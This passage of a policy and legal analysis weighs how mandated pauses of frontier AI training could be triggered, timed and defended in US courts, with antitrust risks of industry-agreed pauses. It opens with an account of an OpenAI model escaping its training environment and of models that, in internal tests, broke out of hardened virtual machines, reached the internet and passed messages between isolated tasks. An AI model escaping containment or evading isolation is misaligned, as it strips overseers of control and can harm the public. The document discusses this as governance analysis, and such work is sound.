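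*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published by KSL, calls the access brief and limited. It dates the escape to September 2, but September 20 fits better with the start of the pause.

This time OpenAI made the restart depend on new safeguards. It barred internet access for frontier training and built several layers of isolation around its models, creating what *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world". It also had its strongest models attack these defences. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. By November, OpenAI said a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

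Eleven days at the November rate is a growth factor of only 1.07, so OpenAI substantially changed its security with only a modest delay. But OpenAI alone decided that the safeguards were good enough. On October 22, three weeks after work resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. KSL does not say how serious they were. Even so, the findings are a good reason to have outsiders review the safeguards before work resumes.

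### The September escape under three kinds of law

The dates below are illustrative. No such law was in force in September, and some of the rules are variations on existing proposals. The emergency order uses the periods in the July FRONTIER Act, the 30-day waiting period is taken from merger and drug law, and the two-week automatic halt is taken from OpenAI's August pause.

| Rule | Halt begins | Halt ends | Growth at trend |
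|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI did | September 20 | October 1 | 1.07 |
| Emergency order, if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophe | September 23 | November 7, or February 5, 2027 if a full final order follows; earlier if OpenAI meets the conditions | 1.3 or 2.3 |
| 30-day wait before release | Never | Not applicable | None |
| 30-day wait before restarting, added to OpenAI's own pause | September 20, with the wait itself starting on October 1 | October 31, unless officials object | 1.3 |
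| Automatic two-week halt after any escape | September 20 | October 4 | 1.09 |

The Secretary of Commerce probably would not have issued the emergency order. OpenAI would have had 72 hours, until September 23, to report the loss of control. But the Secretary would have needed to find that a model that had been online briefly and hurt nobody posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If OpenAI had trained the model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the Secretary would have had no power over it. The Kill Switch Act has a looser trigger but allows 15 days for a report, so OpenAI could have filed on October 5, after it had restarted.

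A wait before release would never have begun, because this was a research model. A wait before a developer deliberately gives a model internet access would not have begun either, because OpenAI had not meant to give it any. A waiting period would help here only if the law attached it to the restart, as drug law does when a company must respond to a clinical hold. OpenAI would have filed its new safeguards on October 1, and officials would have had until October 31 to object. The outside evaluators' findings of October 22 would have arrived in time for officials to consider them.

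An automatic halt would have begun soonest, if the law counted the escape itself as the trigger and someone could carry out the halt despite the broken kill switch. The escape would not have triggered a halt based on a threshold for computation or ability. The automatic halt would have ended on October 4 with the vulnerabilities still undiscovered. If it had covered every developer with a similar model, as Alaga and Schuett propose, Anthropic and Google might have lost two weeks over a faulty filter at OpenAI, although they might also have checked their own filters.

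In this case, an automatic stop followed by an outside check before the restart would have been the most useful combination. It would have delayed OpenAI about 30 days longer than its own pause did, assuming the reviewers needed the full month. That is a significant delay when the best open-weight model is only 93 days behind on general benchmarks. An early release, like the one merging companies can request, would shorten it.

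### A date, a renewal or a condition

A fixed end date works best when a halt begins before anyone understands the problem. No one has to decide when the halt should end, and a false alarm delays development for a known time. But a company can wait it out. Finke adds that an expiry date gives interested parties a set time to lobby for or against renewal.

Under a renewable term, the halt lapses unless the official justifies extending it. This suits a danger that may outlast the first order, but each justification has to be more than a copy of the last. The law could require new test results each time and have a court or an outside panel review a second renewal.

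A release condition works best for a known fault. OpenAI could describe the gap in its filters and what it would take to close it, so "train offline, and let outside testers try to get out" would have been a workable condition in September. Nobody could write an equally precise condition for a general worry that AI is advancing too fast, which is why long halts are so hard to end. A condition also needs a deadline for a ruling on whether it has been met, or a slow reviewer could prolong a halt indefinitely after an eleven-day repair.

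A legislature can lift a pause in stages. Finke separates conditions that end an agreement from those that only loosen it, and expects governments to raise a limit in steps. OpenAI restarted in a similar way, resuming training without restoring internet access. A law could allow offline training first, then internal use, then internet access, with a test before each step.

These choices can be combined into a short fixed halt, with a stated condition for ending it early and limited renewals if that condition is still unmet. As a rule of thumb, an official should have to review the order before the time horizon has doubled, because by then the evidence behind the order will be about much weaker models. At the November rate, terms of 30, 80 or 90 days are short enough, but a single six-month term is too long. If the doubling time fell to 55 days, even 80 days would be too long.

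The law could therefore set a maximum term and require the regulator to shorten it as progress speeds up, much as the SEC replaced triggers set in points with percentage triggers after rising share prices had made the old ones outdated. METR's data is better suited to adjusting the term than to triggering a halt, because the estimated doubling time barely changed in ErnestScribbler's checks, while the horizons of individual models changed a lot.

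## Whether a mandated pause would survive in court

A government could choose a sensible trigger and length for a pause and still lose in court, as the Interior Department did less than four weeks after it suspended deepwater drilling. In the United States, the legal survival of an AI pause would depend mostly on whether Congress had voted for it. A President acting alone would have a weak case. A statute would probably survive if the halt was short, although developers would have several constitutional arguments of varying strength against it.

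### The steel seizure of 1952

When the steelworkers' contracts ran out at the end of 1951, the country was fighting in Korea and President Truman wanted the mills to keep running. The union agreed to put off its strike while a federal board considered wages, and it waited 99 days, longer than the 80 days a Taft-Hartley injunction would have lasted. Truman could still have asked for an injunction, but he thought it unfair to make the workers wait another 80 days. On April 8, 1952, hours before the strike was due to start, he ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills.

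No statute gave Truman the power to seize the steel mills, so the government's lawyers relied on his general authority as President and commander in chief. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that Truman had in effect made a law, which only Congress may do. Congress had considered giving Presidents a seizure power while debating the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947 but decided against it. After the ruling, the steelworkers struck for 53 days.

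Courts now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. If Congress has been silent, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances.

An order to stop training a model, without a statute authorizing it, would probably fall into that zone, because Congress has neither granted such a power nor voted it down. The President would have a better excuse than Truman did, since no existing law offers another way to delay a training run. But Black's main point, that an emergency does not by itself entitle a President to make rules for private companies, would still apply.

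### What a President could do with existing law

The government would therefore look for an existing statute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a President make companies fill defence orders before other work, and allocate materials and facilities. These powers are meant to get things made, and Lawfare points out that Congress designed them for steel mills and tank factories. In *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, Rinehart (2024) found no clear provision in the act that would let a President stop a company's own AI system. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests, which is a much smaller demand.

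A determined government might use the Defense Production Act indirectly, by ordering a developer to give defence customers so much of its computing power that little is left for training. Presidents have stretched the act before. Grabow (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains in *The Defense Production Act* that both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries in the name of national defence. However, companies have no reason to sue over subsidies they receive, whereas a developer forced to stop work would probably sue within days. Congress extended the act only through September 2026, so any later use would need a further extension.

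The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a President "prevent or prohibit" transactions, but it would be hard to apply to an American company training a model in an American data centre. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. The decision rested on the difference between regulating and taxing, so it doesn't directly rule out a prohibition. However, the court also described two limits that matter more for AI. The threat must come mainly from outside the United States, and the President may act only on property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Government lawyers could point to foreign investors or customers, but it would be hard to present the company's own model as a foreign threat.

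The act's Berman Amendment also forbids restrictions on "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says one could argue that an AI model and its answers qualify.

In the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices would have required clear authorisation from Congress before a President uses a vague statute for something of great economic importance, even in an emergency. Three more justices reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text, so this requirement is not yet the court's rule for emergency statutes. Roberts and the two justices who agreed with him would have good reason to apply it to an order halting the whole AI industry.

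The remaining candidate is export control, which the Commerce Department used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department did not publish its June 12 order, but Bloomberg did four days later. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department cited two powers in the order. One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which the department had used these powers to cover all foreigners worldwide.

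The main difficulty is whether remote use of a model counts as an "export." A customer abroad sends Fable 5 a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The department itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a step that would be unnecessary if existing law already covered such access.

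The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can distil a model from its answers, so giving it access amounts to handing the model over. Harvard Law Review identifies a precedent that complicates this argument. When a company shares software with a foreigner inside the United States, the rules exclude object code, the version that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with effort, partly reconstruct the original program from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the argument for controlling particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, more plausible because the rules cover information necessary to develop other controlled items. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the case may never produce a ruling on these questions.

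Even on the department's reading, export law would barely affect training, because a team of Americans could continue it. The law could stop foreign employees from working with a model's weights, and Rozenshtein warns that those employees may include the researchers a company needs to fix the problem.

### Idle data centres and the right to compensation

Most of these problems would disappear if Congress enacted the pause itself. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which plainly covers models that companies sell nationwide, and in 1959 the Supreme Court upheld Congress's procedure for delaying strikes. Developers would then challenge the pause under the Bill of Rights.

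Developers might start with the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A rule that only restricts how owners use their property can also count as a taking if the restriction is severe enough. Developers with idle data centres would have to overcome *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). In the early 1980s, a planning agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. Landowners argued that they had lost all use of their land during that time and that this automatically entitled them to compensation.

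The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It reasoned that an owner who cannot use land for 32 months can still use it in the years before and after, and that the land recovers its value when the ban ends. The court also feared that officials who had to pay for every delay would rush their planning. But it suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

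A court would weigh three factors from a 1978 case about Grand Central Terminal in New York: the cost to the owner, the effect on the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action.

Developers have a better argument about cost than the landowners did. Land is as useful after a moratorium as before, but an AI chip loses value as newer ones arrive. If a chip has a useful life of five years, an 80-day halt uses up a little over 4 percent of it, and a 32-month halt uses up more than half. However, most proposals for a pause would let companies rent out their computing power or keep serving customers, so the chips would still earn some revenue. The court has also found no taking in older cases where a rule had cut the value of land by 75 percent or more.

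The other factors mostly favour the government. Executives who have publicly endorsed preparations for slowing AI down can't easily claim that a slowdown surprised them. The Supreme Court has also warned businesses that new rules may make their movable property worthless, and chips are movable property. A safety rule that covers every frontier developer is easier to defend than one aimed at a single company. But if officials carried the chips away, the company would almost certainly be entitled to payment.

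A developer that won a property-rights claim would normally receive compensation, but the pause would remain in force. Property rights are therefore more likely to make a long pause expensive for the government than to make it illegal.

### Whether training a model is speech

A free-speech claim is more dangerous to a pause, because a court that accepted it could block the law. The argument goes back to the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software, even by posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held by two votes to one that source code is a form of speech and that the licence rule unlawfully restrained its publication. The next year, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, the Sixth Circuit also held that the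 First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

AI developers could argue that a model is software too, and that stopping them from training one is like stopping an author from writing. Rinehart quotes John Villasenor of Brookings, who sees "a good (though untested) argument" for a right to train a large model on lawfully collected data.

These precedents are weaker than they look. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in the Bernstein case, which Rinehart calls the benchmark, to rehear the case, and never replaced it after the government relaxed its rules. The Sixth Circuit told judges to consider what a program does when run, as well as the ideas it expresses. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same disputes, that the government may put export controls on intangible code.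 The two readings can be reconciled because publishing code is speech, but the government may still regulate the code's practical effects if it has good enough reasons.

The main reply to the developers is that training is conduct rather than speech. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, but nobody reads the computations in a training run. A law that stops any run above a certain number of operations applies equally to models that write poems and models that design proteins. Under United States v. O'Brien (1968), a case about burning a draft card, the government may restrict partly expressive conduct if it has a substantial reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more expression than necessary. A short halt meant to keep models from escaping control seems likely to pass that test.

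Developers could answer that courts also protect the steps that lead to speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though these were only materials for producing speech. The argument that training is conduct is even weaker if a law selects models by the information they might provide, such as how to make a virus, because such a law looks like content regulation.

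The legal risk also depends on which stage of development the law stops. A ban on releasing open-weight models would forbid a company to publish something, as the encryption rules did. A ban on publishing research would clearly restrain speech. The coordinated pausing scheme calls for developers to withhold research related to a dangerous model, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research into better training methods. If a law imposed such secrecy on people who had not agreed to it, they could bring a much stronger challenge than a developer that had to stop its computers for 80 days. This is a particular problem for very long moratoria, which need limits on research to remain effective.

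### The ruling against New Mexico's handgun wait

In August 2025 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Mexico and neighbouring states, found that New Mexico's seven-day cooling-off period for most gun buyers was probably unconstitutional. Samuel Ortega, a retired police officer who already owned several guns, had passed the background check immediately but still had to wait. In *Ortega v. Grisham*, Judge Tymkovich (2025) reasoned that a right to keep arms must include a right to acquire them. Tymkovich also found that waits longer than a background check required were too recent to count as a historical tradition, because states had not imposed them until the 1990s. The full court refused to rehear the case that December.

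Studies of how many deaths waiting periods prevent played almost no part in this reasoning. The Supreme Court has told judges to test gun laws against the text and history of the Second Amendment, and Tymkovich refused to weigh the benefits of a delay against its burden. That test is the main reason the ruling may not carry over to AI, since no constitutional provision mentions a right to train models. If a court treated a pause as ordinary business regulation, the government would need only a rational basis for it, not a similar law from the eighteenth century.

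One passage in the opinion could still help a developer who had persuaded a court that training or releasing a model is speech. Tymkovich compared the gun law to a one-week wait before publishing news, which would obviously be unconstitutional, and wrote that the government generally can't delay a right because people might misuse it. But he conceded in a footnote that courts have allowed waiting periods or advance notice for other activities, including abortions, marriages and parades.

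Courts disagree about waiting periods even for guns. In April 2026 the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, unanimously let Maine enforce a 72-hour wait for gun buyers (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *First Circuit Upholds 72-Hour Waiting Period Law*, 2026). The court held that the Second Amendment protects having and carrying guns, and that a rule about when a buyer may collect one regulates an earlier step. The challengers asked the Supreme Court in August to resolve the disagreement.

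If the Supreme Court takes the case, AI developers will have some reason to follow it, because their free-speech argument also depends on extending a right to cover a step that comes before its exercise. The First Circuit's approach would make that argument harder, and Tymkovich's would make it easier.

### Stopping first and holding a hearing later

The Constitution also requires due process, which usually means that the government must hear an owner's side before it takes something valuable. Dangerous situations are an exception. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago ordinance that let inspectors seize and destroy spoiled food and left the owner to sue afterwards.

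A closer precedent for AI is a 1981 Supreme Court decision about surface coal mines. Federal inspectors could order a mine to stop immediately if it put the public in imminent danger, and officials then had five days to answer a request for temporary relief. A lower court wanted them to answer within 24 hours because a mining company might lose a great deal of money in five days. The Supreme Court decided that five days was soon enough, partly because the law gave inspectors specific criteria to follow.

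The later hearing must come soon enough to be useful. In 1979 the court ruled on New York's 15-day suspension of John Barchi, a racehorse trainer whose horse had failed a drug test. It held that the state could suspend him before a hearing but had violated the Constitution by not guaranteeing a prompt one afterward, since a trainer might serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The same objection would apply to a two-week AI halt with a hearing in the third week. Regulators can have longer if someone independent has already reviewed the evidence. In 1988 the court let bank regulators take up to 90 days to decide the case of a suspended bank president whom a grand jury had already indicted.

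The July version of the FRONTIER Act does well by these standards, since it provides for notice where there is time, written findings and a quick hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same five-day limit as the mining law, but treats the Secretary's silence as a refusal. The developer can then go to an appeals court, which normally reviews a written record and doesn't hear witnesses. A developer could object that it never got a proper chance to contest the evidence, but adding a hearing to the bill would easily fix this.

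The order against Fable 5 provided much less procedural protection. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the licence requirement took effect immediately. The company had some warning but no formal way to contest the evidence. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual rules on agency procedure and judicial review, so a company subject to them has fewer ways to sue than it would under either bill.

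Congress could impose an industry-wide moratorium without giving each developer a hearing, because the Supreme Court has held since 1915 that the government does not owe individual hearings when a rule applies to a large class of people. Hearings matter more when a halt starts because a particular model failed a test. The developer can dispute the result, and a rival can dispute officials' decision to class its model as "similar".

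### Pauses that companies agree among themselves

Laboratories that agreed among themselves to pause would avoid most of these constitutional questions, which concern government action, but they would risk violating the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They might condemn a joint pause without that weighing, because it closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

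The act punishes agreements, so the risk depends on how the companies come to pause. The table is based on Felstead's analysis of several versions of coordinated pausing.

| How the pause comes about | Is there an agreement between competitors? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | No | Low |
| Each developer separately hires the same auditor, who tells the others to stop when one model fails | Arguably | Medium |
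| Developers sign a pausing agreement with each other | Yes | High |
| A statute requires them to stop | No, because they are obeying the law | Largely gone |

A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it applied the rule of reason. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry can't exempt itself by arguing that competition is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about frontier AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal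 enforcement policy.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers filed a proposed class action claiming that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. An agreement may be hard to prove from public statements, since executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything, but a signed pause with inspections would remove that difficulty.

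AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one recalled that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies instead, perhaps as letters about specific plans. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not bind the courts or stop customers from suing.

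The Defense Production Act already offers one narrow way around the problem, by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims if the government approves their agreement as helping to provide for national defence. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let competing companies coordinate medical supplies. Approving an agreement to produce less would be a novel use, and the companies would need an administration willing to approve it.

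A statutory duty to pause carries less antitrust risk than an agreement between developers because it replaces that agreement. Developers may lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has long protected joint petitions to the government. If Congress merely encouraged developers to negotiate their own limits, it would need to add an explicit antitrust exemption, because the resulting deal would still be an agreement between competitors. A duty to stop training also wouldn't protect developers who used the halt to fix prices or divide up customers.
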